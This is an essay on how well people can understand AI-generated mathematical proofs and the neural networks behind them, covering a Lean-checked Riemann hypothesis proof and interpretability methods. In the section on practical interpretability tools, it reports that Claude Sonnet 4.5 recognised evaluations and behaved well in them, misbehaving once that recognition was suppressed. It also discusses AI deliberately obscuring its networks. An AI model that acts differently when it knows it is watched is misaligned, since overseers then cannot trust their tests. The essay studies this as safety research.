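AI systems can already write acceptable expositions of some proofs. In a test called First Proof, referees judged four systems' answers to ten unpublished research problems. For seven, at least one answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. But Tao finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea too briefly. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave traces, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful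 lemma, from which readers can see where to slow down.

Verification has become faster partly because of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. Lean expands the author's code into elementary logical steps, and a proof checker called the kernel tests each one. To prove that the product of two odd numbers is odd, a textbook author might multiply 2*a* + 1 by 2*b* + 1 and call the result clearly odd. In Lean, the author has to show that the product equals 2*c* + 1 for some whole number *c*, for instance by giving *c* = 2*ab* + *a* + *b*, and the kernel rejects the proof if the algebra is wrong. Most authors build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems already written in Lean.

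### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about functions that turn a list of complex numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that if such a function never sends two nearby inputs to the same output, it never sends two distant inputs to the same output either.

In July 2026 Anthropic's AI model Fable helped to find a counterexample. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

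- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who knows some algebra can check it. The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The function's Jacobian, which measures how much the function stretches or shrinks small regions, is −2 everywhere. Because this is never zero, nearby inputs never share an output.

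The calculation doesn't show where the function came from. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao explains why the function looks like a miracle. It has degree seven, so its Jacobian could have had degree 18, and every coefficient of the Jacobian except the constant has to be zero. Tao counts 1,299 equations, against 120 coefficients in a polynomial of degree seven. His formula gives 1,329 equations, and the function contains three polynomials, so there are 360 coefficients to choose. That is still far fewer coefficients than equations, and a blind search would have had little chance of finding the function.

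Within days mathematicians had found an explanation, which starts with ordinary multiplication. The cubic polynomial *t*³ − 6*t*² + 11*t* − 6 is zero when *t* is 1, 2 or 3. It is therefore the product of a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways:

- (*t* − 1)(*t*² − 5*t* + 6)
- (*t* − 2)(*t*² − 4*t* + 3)
- (*t* − 3)(*t*² − 3*t* + 2)

So multiplication sends three different pairs to the same product. But someone who knew that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1 could work out the exact pair from the product, because only one of the cubic's roots is close to 1. The conjecture ruled out a map like this, in which distant pairs can share a product although nearby pairs can't.

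Two problems remain. Doubling the linear polynomial and halving the quadratic one gives a nearby kind of duplicate, and a pair has five coefficients when the counterexample needs three inputs. If the pair is *at* + *b* and *ct*² + *dt* + *e*, two equations solve both problems:

*a*²*e* − *abd* + *b*²*c* = 1 and *ad* + *bc* = 1

The equation on the left rules out the doubling and stops the two polynomials from sharing a root. Together the equations define a three-dimensional shape in five-dimensional space. The counterexample works only if polynomial formulas match the points of this shape one-to-one with the points of ordinary three-dimensional space.

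For any *a* other than zero, the equations determine *d* and *e* from *a*, *b* and *c*, so that part of the shape is simple. Problems could arise at *a* = 0, where the equations become *b*²*c* = 1 and *bc* = 1. Their only solution is *b* = *c* = 1, and a page of algebra shows that the two parts of the shape join smoothly. There are essentially three choices for the equation on the right, and only this one works. Tao could verify that by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it.

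This is still good evidence of understanding. Tao's construction lets a reader predict that the Jacobian will be constant and recover the original function through simple changes of variable. His explanation replaces more than a thousand unexplained cancellations with one. Someone who had never seen the AI's formula could rebuild it from the idea of multiplying polynomials.

### Proofs built from known ideas

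The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula estimates this number to within about 1.1 million. More generally, it implies that the error for primes up to *x* is not much larger than √*x*. A weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, limits the error to roughly *x*^θ for some fixed θ below 1.

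Mathematicians usually state both hypotheses in terms of the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that Bernhard Riemann studied in 1859. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is that none of them has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis on 6 October 2026, along with 376 other results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts understood how the proof worked within two weeks, unlike other recent AI proofs. Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one connected existing concepts in a surprising way. It relied in part on techniques that Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, two of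 the number theorists studying it, had helped to pioneer, so they already had much of the background without which the proof would have been baffling.

Two computer scientists, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, also understood an AI's proof well enough to simplify and strengthen it. The proof covers two problems. One is to find three numbers in a list of *n* numbers that add up to zero, known as 3SUM, and the other is to find the shortest route between every two places in a network of *n* places. The best methods took about *n*² steps for the first and *n*³ for the second, and many researchers assumed that no method could do substantially better. In October 2026 an internal Anthropic model lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

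For a list of a million numbers, *n*^1.9992 is only about 1% less than *n*², so the result matters for its ideas rather than its speed. Strengthening a proof is better evidence of understanding than summarizing it, because it normally requires knowing which steps can be improved. But experts choose which proofs to work on, so these cases don't show how hard the rest of OpenAI's 377 results would be to understand.

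### Seventeen million lines

The next month, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which help mathematicians count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files and a four-page note that did not contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) explains that Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document.

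Alpöge had mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and the real one was about 60,000. Reading the Lean files at the 500 lines an hour that SmartBear recommends for code review would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

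Computers needed less than a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement from the day after the release, certifies the proof on the basis of four checks:

1. **The statement is right.** The Riemann hypothesis was already written down in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled all the files and obtained the same exported proof.
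3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched Alpöge's theorem. This rules out a trick such as quietly redefining the zeta function.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

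Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound. All the checkers in the fourth step read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists results from the evening of the release. The exported proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes. One checker, con-leche, checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80. The theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge and Claude had not added a hidden assumption. A third checker reached its time limit on five of the 175,187 files but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

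*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an independent audit of the files, takes its title from the worry that a proof could fail if one of its definitions were true of everything. If a definition called "small" in the middle of the proof turned out to be true of every number, a reader who trusted the name would misunderstand the argument. But the theorem would still hold, because the kernel's check doesn't depend on names and the final statement doesn't use that definition.

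People still had to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through it clause by clause, because no machine can tell whether the words mean what mathematicians intend. The line about the zeta function comes from Mathlib, but those about *L*-functions came with the release. Two of them apply only to zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0. With "greater than or equal to" instead, they would be false, since some *L*-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. Anyone who trusts the checkers has to read about twenty lines instead of 17 million, but must read them very carefully.

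### How the proof became shorter

About two hundred volunteers began to tidy the files almost immediately. In five days they cut the proof by 16%, to 14.6 million lines. On 25 November, Luke Sernau posted a rewritten version he had produced with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it runs to about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. He found that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems as the original, and six kernels accepted it.

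The compact edition is less than half a per cent as long as the original, but Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) show in *Pruned or Rewritten?* that most of the original was used. They traced everything that the main theorems in the volunteers' version depend on, which included 94.8% of all the definitions and lemmas. Deleting the others would have saved only 2.8% of the lines that definitions and lemmas take up.

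A proof can use every one of its steps and still be roundabout, like a drive from London to Oxford by way of Edinburgh. Removing unused steps or tidying the rest won't make the route any shorter. Sernau's rewriting provides a different route. Takamatsu and colleagues compared the volunteers' version with a new one based on the readable edition. Only 47 of the new version's 26,018 definitions and theorems matched anything in the old one, and nine of those were the fixed statements of what to prove. The new version had 33 times fewer entries, but the typical entry was still between 13 and 14 lines long.

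So the length of an AI's first proof is a poor guide to how long the proof has to be. Alpöge had not tried to keep his version short and had guessed that most of it was unnecessary. But it is unclear whether people did the shortening themselves, because nobody has published how Sernau, his colleagues and Claude divided the work.

The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, which fits the earlier point that a short program for producing an object may explain nothing about it. The rewritten proof is also better organised than the volunteers' version, whose main parts all depend on one another, according to Takamatsu and colleagues. The new version has a general library that does not depend on the rest of the proof, so people can study the library first.

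Not every long proof shrinks this much. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1977 proof of the four-colour theorem needed a computer to check nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions. Twenty years later, other mathematicians reduced the number to 633, still far too many to check by hand.

### What people have understood so far

The first useful guides to the Riemann proof outlined its structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components and describes the argument in three steps. The first step proves an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes. The second shows that no zero can have a real part above ½, because it would eventually push the sum over that limit. The third uses the fact that nontrivial zeros off the line with real part ½ come in pairs that mirror each other across it, so no nontrivial zero can have a real part below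 ½ either.

Almost all the difficulty is in proving the limit. For the atlas, Lean checked the rest of the argument separately, with the limit as an assumption. That part uses only the statement of the limit, so a reader can understand how the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why the limit holds.

Other maps are less reliable. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* maps every file in the original release and colours each one by its field of mathematics. A program guesses the field from the terms in the file, and its guess matches a language model's reading only about half the time. The map can show where most of the code lies, but its labels are too unreliable to serve as an explanation.

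Two accounts make the easier steps of the argument clearer, but neither proves the hardest one. Rubinstein, with help from three AI systems, posted a 164-page account one day after the release and a 265-page version the next day. The longer draft explains carefully how the limit implies the Riemann hypothesis, but it reduces the limit to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the essential arithmetic bound unproved.

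The most complete account so far is Liu (2026), *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It follows Sernau's arrangement but relies only on published mathematics and never refers to the Lean code. It is nearly 700 pages long, so a mathematician reading five pages a day would need about four and a half months to finish it. Only about seven pages cover the steps from the limit to the hypothesis. AI systems helped Baiying Liu with the drafting, reasoning and checking. A reader has found one error, which Liu acknowledges.

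Liu's introduction does give the central idea of the hard part. The proof estimates the size of one large determinant, which measures the volume that a set of vectors spans, in two different ways. Let *R* measure how large the prime sum is, and let *m* be the number of steps in a chain of constructions called theta lifts. On a logarithmic scale, and leaving out many details, one estimate shows that the size is at least *A* minus some small errors. The other shows that it is at most *A* − *mR* plus some small errors. Since the lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one:

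*m* × *R* ≤ small errors

A longer chain therefore gives a tighter limit on the prime sum. The proof uses about √*x* steps to study primes up to *x*, so the limit shrinks roughly like 1/√*x*, which is what the Riemann hypothesis requires.

Even from this outline, a reader can predict what a change would do. If the chain had only about *x*^(1/4) steps and everything else still worked, the limit would shrink like 1/*x*^(1/4). The argument would then rule out only zeros with a real part above ¾, a version of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. A much longer chain cannot work, because it would rule out the zeros on the line itself, and infinitely many exist. Some estimate must therefore fail when the chain grows too long. Asking mathematicians which estimate fails, and why, would be a good test of whether they understand the proof.

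On 29 November Liu and the AI company AxiomMath separately released proofs that extend the result to a wider family of functions. Both proofs use the same determinant strategy but reach the result by different routes. Extending a proof used to be strong evidence that somebody understood it, because it was almost impossible to do without that understanding. It is weaker evidence now, because an AI system can do much of the work.

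People have had very little time. When Sernau posted the rewriting, the accompanying notes said that no mathematician had read it through. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. Proofs by people can also take years to absorb. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003. It took up only about 70 pages, but other mathematicians spent some three years writing it out in full, and their accounts ran to hundreds of pages.

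### What a proof is for

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede object that an unintelligible proof doesn't serve the purpose of a proof. If that purpose is to give people reasons they can grasp and share, a proof nobody can follow has failed, no matter how many computer checks it passes.

Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread feeling among mathematicians that solving problems was always a proxy for increasing human understanding. The proxy worked as long as people could rarely solve a hard problem without learning something. Sanderson proposes that mathematicians now give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given new proofs.

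But proofs also establish what is true. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those results no longer need that assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. A checked proof also makes understanding easier. Sernau could cut more than 99% of the original proof and have computers confirm within hours that what remained still proved the theorem. Someone simplifying an unchecked proof would have to worry that the original was wrong or that they had introduced an error.

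The objection therefore applies best to proofs that stay unintelligible. For a few days the Jacobian counterexample was only a formula that worked, and then people explained it. It is uncertain whether people will explain the Riemann proof too, but it has already gone from 17 million lines of code to an argument whose main idea fits in a paragraph.

The objection becomes stronger if AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them. Number theorists had spent about two weeks on the quasi-Riemann proof when Quanta reported that they had unpacked it. At that pace, one group of experts would need more than 14 years to work through the 377 results that OpenAI announced on a single day, though many of those results may be easier and others may not be worth the effort.

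### Why mathematics is an easy case

Mathematicians had more than 160 years to agree on exactly what the Riemann hypothesis means, and they can write it in one line. Nobody has a comparable specification for a plan to stop an epidemic without causing serious harm. A slight change to one inequality would have made even the twenty lines about zeros false, and an expert could notice the error because the subject is so precise.

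Whether a proof is valid depends only on what is in the file, but Thompson's circuit depended on properties of the silicon that its wiring diagram left out. A correct proof also does no damage while people are still trying to understand it, whereas a drug might harm patients in a way that nobody thought to test for.

Mathematicians can also check a simpler proof almost immediately, while a simpler drug would need new trials. A short proof of a theorem establishes as much as a long one, but the physicists who simplified the neutron-star detector so that they could explain it had to give up half its sensitivity.

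## How far can people take a neural network apart?

The AI systems that found these proofs are neural networks, and a superintelligence would probably be one too. Its designs might also include neural networks, for example to steer a vehicle or read medical scans. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Its developers choose its size, its training data and what the training rewards. An automatic search of the kind Flint described then adjusts the weights, so there are no designer's notes explaining their values.

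Researchers who study neural networks have an advantage over the people who studied Thompson's circuit. They can read every number in a network, change any of them and run it again, and no hidden property of the silicon affects the result. But they still need to divide the numbers into parts that mean something. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the lack of understanding of how AI works essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He also thought recent breakthroughs had put researchers on track to build something like an MRI scanner for AI.

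### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this word is inside quotation marks". A circuit is a group of features and connections that produces some behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. Features are often hard to identify from single neurons, the units that each combine many numbers into one, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

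A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern across several neurons. Suppose a network represents three features with only two neurons, using these patterns:

- French: (1, 0)
- computer code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

To test for a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in the feature's pattern and adds the results. If French is the only feature present, the test for French gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so a positive result means the feature is present. The test still works for French poetry, where the two patterns are added together. It fails only if all three features are present, because the patterns then cancel out. Such texts are rare, so the network can represent an extra feature with few errors. But all three features affect the first neuron,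 so a researcher who studied that neuron alone would find no single meaning for it.

### Dictionaries and attribution graphs

Researchers try to undo superposition with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns. For any input, adding up a few of these patterns approximately reproduces the first network's neuron values. Researchers then name each pattern by looking at the texts that activate it. To find out how much the dictionary misses, they replace the real neuron values with the approximate ones and measure how much worse the first network becomes at predicting text.

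OpenAI researchers built a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that substituting it for a single layer made GPT-4 predict text only as well as it would have after 10% of its training. A network improves fastest early in training, so this doesn't mean the dictionary missed 90% of what GPT-4 does. But as with the networks that identify top quarks, the part it missed may be what makes GPT-4 better than weaker models.

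Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on these dictionaries and was disappointed with the results. The team reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had expected classifiers built from dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Dictionaries also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models.

These methods are hard to judge because nobody knows what the right features are. To create an answer key, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose neurons have fairly clear meanings. They used it to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which learn how a layer turns its inputs into outputs. The transcoders' patterns were 52.6% more similar to those of the model's neurons than the autoencoders' patterns were.

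In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how a model reaches an answer. They replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with transcoders, which are easier to interpret, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt showing which features influenced which others. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describes a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that the graph reflected how the model reached its answer.

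The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that the largest substitute's most likely next word matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs do not fully explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words affect the current one. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so even a thousand graphs might not reveal what the model would do with another prompt.

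### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into pieces instead of relying on a substitute for the network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) required the pieces to add up to the original weights, each piece to be simple, and the network to need only a few of them for any one input. That first method needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the approach more practical, but still only for very small networks.

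In 2026 Bushnaq, Braun and a larger team applied a new version to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Each piece is a table of weights made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row. For example, the column (1, 3) and the row (2, 5) give a table with rows (2, 5) and (6, 15). Each piece responds to one pattern in its input and adds one pattern to its output.

For each word, the method estimates which pieces the model needs. Weakening or removing the others in any combination should then not change the output much. Removing them all at once would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although both affect the calculation. During training, a program therefore searched for the most damaging combinations.

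The model used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 at each position in a text. The intact model typically gives the correct next word, or fragment of a word, a probability of about 6.7%. With only the necessary pieces, that probability falls to about 5.3%, a level the original model reached after 12% of its training. Other ways of choosing and weakening pieces matched the original model at between 8% and 27% of its training. These results compare well with the equivalent figure of 10% for GPT-4, because the GPT-4 dictionary replaced only one layer, though GPT-4 is a vastly larger model.

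The pieces also helped the researchers change the model. They rewrote by hand part of how it predicts emotions, and got the results they expected. But the division into necessary and unnecessary pieces is not always reliable. After the program had spent 20 steps searching for a damaging combination of "unnecessary" pieces, the model's text still made some sense. After 160 steps, the model's predictions had almost nothing in common with the original predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues think a good decomposition need not survive every such attack, but they do not know exactly how much it should survive.

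Even after a perfect decomposition, one person reading 10,000 pieces at ten minutes each would need about ten months of full-time work. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with 670 billion parameters would take more than 8,000 years, not counting the time needed to study how the pieces affect one another.

### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to take apart, much as Clune and colleagues did by penalising connections. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

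The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they froze the rest of the model at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model did depend on it.

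The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron activates at any quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the quotation has to end, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there, which leads to a closing mark of the same type.

A circuit for closing lists provides better evidence of understanding, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake. Python lists begin and end with square brackets, so a list of lists ends with two closing brackets. The circuit estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that the model would leave out the second closing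 bracket if the list was long enough, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so what people learn from a sparse network may also apply to ordinary ones.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger sparse models are more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers studied only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and studying each one took about a day.

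In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested a much broader sample. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. They then checked the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. If the rule was right, the first restoration would undo most of the damage from removing the weight, and the second would undo little.

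| Model | Weights with a rule that fits the original text | Weights with a rule that reliably fits new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These figures leave out weights that are exactly zero. Sparse training clearly helps, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still had no reliable short rule. Some of them may make sense only as part of a group. The results for ordinary models also suggest that explanations in general need testing on new data, because nearly all the rules that seemed to fit Pythia's weights failed the stricter test on new text.

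### Proofs and estimates from explanations

A good explanation of a network should also make it easier to prove how well the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. This takes about 140 trillion operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks.

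The researchers found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copy the number with the most weight. If the inputs include 10 and 15, the 15 gets about 3.4⁵, or more than 400, times as much weight as the 10. A proof that used part of this explanation needed about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than testing every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%. Proofs shorter than this one guaranteed much lower accuracy. In general, proofs that used more understanding were shorter, and among proofs of the same length, those based on more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees.

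No one could test a language model on every possible input. The 67-million-parameter model accepts texts of up to 512 symbols from a vocabulary of about 50,000, which allows more than 10^2,400 inputs. Any proof about all of them would have to rely on the model's structure.

Small unexplained effects are the main obstacle to proofs about larger networks. Suppose a network has 1,000 of them, each of which can raise or lower a score by 0.01. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.3. But a proof has to cover the case where they all point the same way, which gives a total of 10. In a large network, the worst case soon becomes so bad that the proof guarantees nothing useful. Later work has extended compact proofs to networks that do clock arithmetic and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed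 explanations of those networks again gave better guarantees. It proposes extending the proofs to more complicated models by using dictionaries that cover several layers at once.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, avoids the worst case by aiming for an accurate estimate rather than a proof. The estimate has to come from the network's weights, without running the network on examples. The Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes networks that find the second-largest number in a list. For a network with ten parameters and a list of two numbers, the researchers calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They also more or less understand a 32-parameter network, well enough to build a better one by hand.

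Researchers have not fully understood a network with 432 parameters, which picks the second-largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, keeps track of the largest number so far. This gave them an idea for a more accurate network of their own, which is right 99% of the time, but they could not show that most of the original's neurons work the same way.

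Researchers have decomposed a model with 67 million parameters but have not fully explained one with 432, mainly because the two projects set different standards. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted pieces that people could interpret and that roughly reproduced the larger model's behaviour. The Alignment Research Center wants to account for nearly everything that makes the smaller network accurate, including the effects of its approximations. Researchers may need something closer to that stricter standard if a rare failure would be disastrous, because a rough explanation could easily leave out the cause.

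*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate the average output of a simple kind of network with very wide layers and random weights, using much less computation than running the network on many sample inputs. AIcrowd, which is running a contest to improve such methods, says they break down as networks get deeper and that estimates for trained networks remain "remarkably hard".

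### What no general method can do

Some of these difficulties would remain even if researchers had better tools. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied tasks such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 possible sets of neurons, far too many to test one by one. The three researchers proved that, under standard assumptions, many of these tasks have no efficient method that works for every network, and that accepting approximate answers often doesn't help. They also found more modest questions that computers can answer efficiently.

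These results are about the hardest possible networks, and trained ones may be easier to take apart. Gao and colleagues, for example, learned how their model closes quotations without finding the smallest possible circuits. But a superintelligence might deliberately make a network hard to understand. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a network can sometimes plant behaviour that no efficient inspection will find. A designer that wanted people to understand the network would have no reason to do this, so how far inspection can go depends partly on the designer's aims.

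### Complete understanding or practical tools

Google DeepMind's team has given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal and now works on specific safety problems. Its leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which at first found no misbehaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers identified a pattern of neuron values that appeared when the model recognised a test, and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Nanda (2025) emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complicated ones.

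The example strongly supports using partial tools, since researchers corrected a dangerously misleading result without knowing how the rest of the model worked. But subtracting the pattern only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, so the true rate may have been higher than 8%. Researchers also had a reason to look for this pattern, whereas a superintelligence might misbehave for a reason nobody had thought of.

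Leo Gao, who worked on the sparse networks, defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that people who don't know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working, and that future AI may be very different from today's. He accepts that complete understanding may be impossible, and says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation. But he thinks researchers could learn to make a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and use what they learned to move on to GPT-2.

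Critics doubt that this would ever explain the largest models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that a terabyte-sized model may have no explanation short enough for people to grasp. A commenter on Gao's post objects that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. Some parts of a network also take over when researchers disable others, which makes even approximate answers less reliable.

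The objection about size is weaker if people need to understand only one property, as with the lift. The objection about hidden structure still applies unless the network has narrow interfaces that limit where that structure could be. Existing networks mostly lack such interfaces, so on present evidence people cannot expect to take a finished frontier model apart completely. It is less clear whether they could train a capable model made of parts they can understand.

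Cost is the most obvious barrier. Gao and colleagues suggest training sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, and a sparse equivalent might need 100 to 1,000 times as many (3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26), comparable to the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025. That would be expensive but possible, if the circuits stayed readable at that size. A sparse version of a current frontier model would cost far more than anyone could pay, unless someone, perhaps a superintelligence, found a much cheaper method. People could check for themselves whether the resulting networks were readable by predicting the effects of changes and testing the predictions, as the OpenAI researchers did with long lists.

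Gao and colleagues also propose a compromise that needs less computing power: training a sparse network to imitate an ordinary one on a single important subject, such as deception. In an early experiment, they linked a sparse model to an ordinary one and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. When they carried this change over to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar link might let people read and change how a frontier model represents deception, but only in situations like those in the sparse network's training data.

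## Can a design be checked without being understood?

People who cannot understand how a neural network works may still be able to check what it produces. Proof checkers accepted the Riemann proof within hours of its release, before any mathematician had read it through. If other designs could be checked this way, people could safely use a superintelligence's work without understanding it. This hope rests on the common observation that checking work usually takes less effort than producing it.

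### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose a panel has four switches, A, B, C and D, and somebody wants a setting that obeys four rules. A setting obeys a rule if at least one of the rule's three conditions holds:

- A is on, B is on, or C is on
- A is off, B is off, or D is off
- B is on, C is off, or D is on
- A is off, C is on, or D is on

If a friend suggests turning on A and D and leaving B and C off, you can confirm in four glances that this works. With 100 switches and 400 rules, a person could still check a suggested setting in about an hour, at ten seconds a rule. But a computer that tried a billion settings a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all. Better methods skip most of the settings, but they too slow down sharply as the hardest puzzles get bigger.

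Computer scientists put such puzzles in a class called NP. A yes-or-no question ("does any setting obey all the rules?") is in NP if every true "yes" comes with some evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Nobody has proved that NP contains any question that a computer can't also answer quickly. Whether it does is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in late November 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) was 96% confident that such questions exist.

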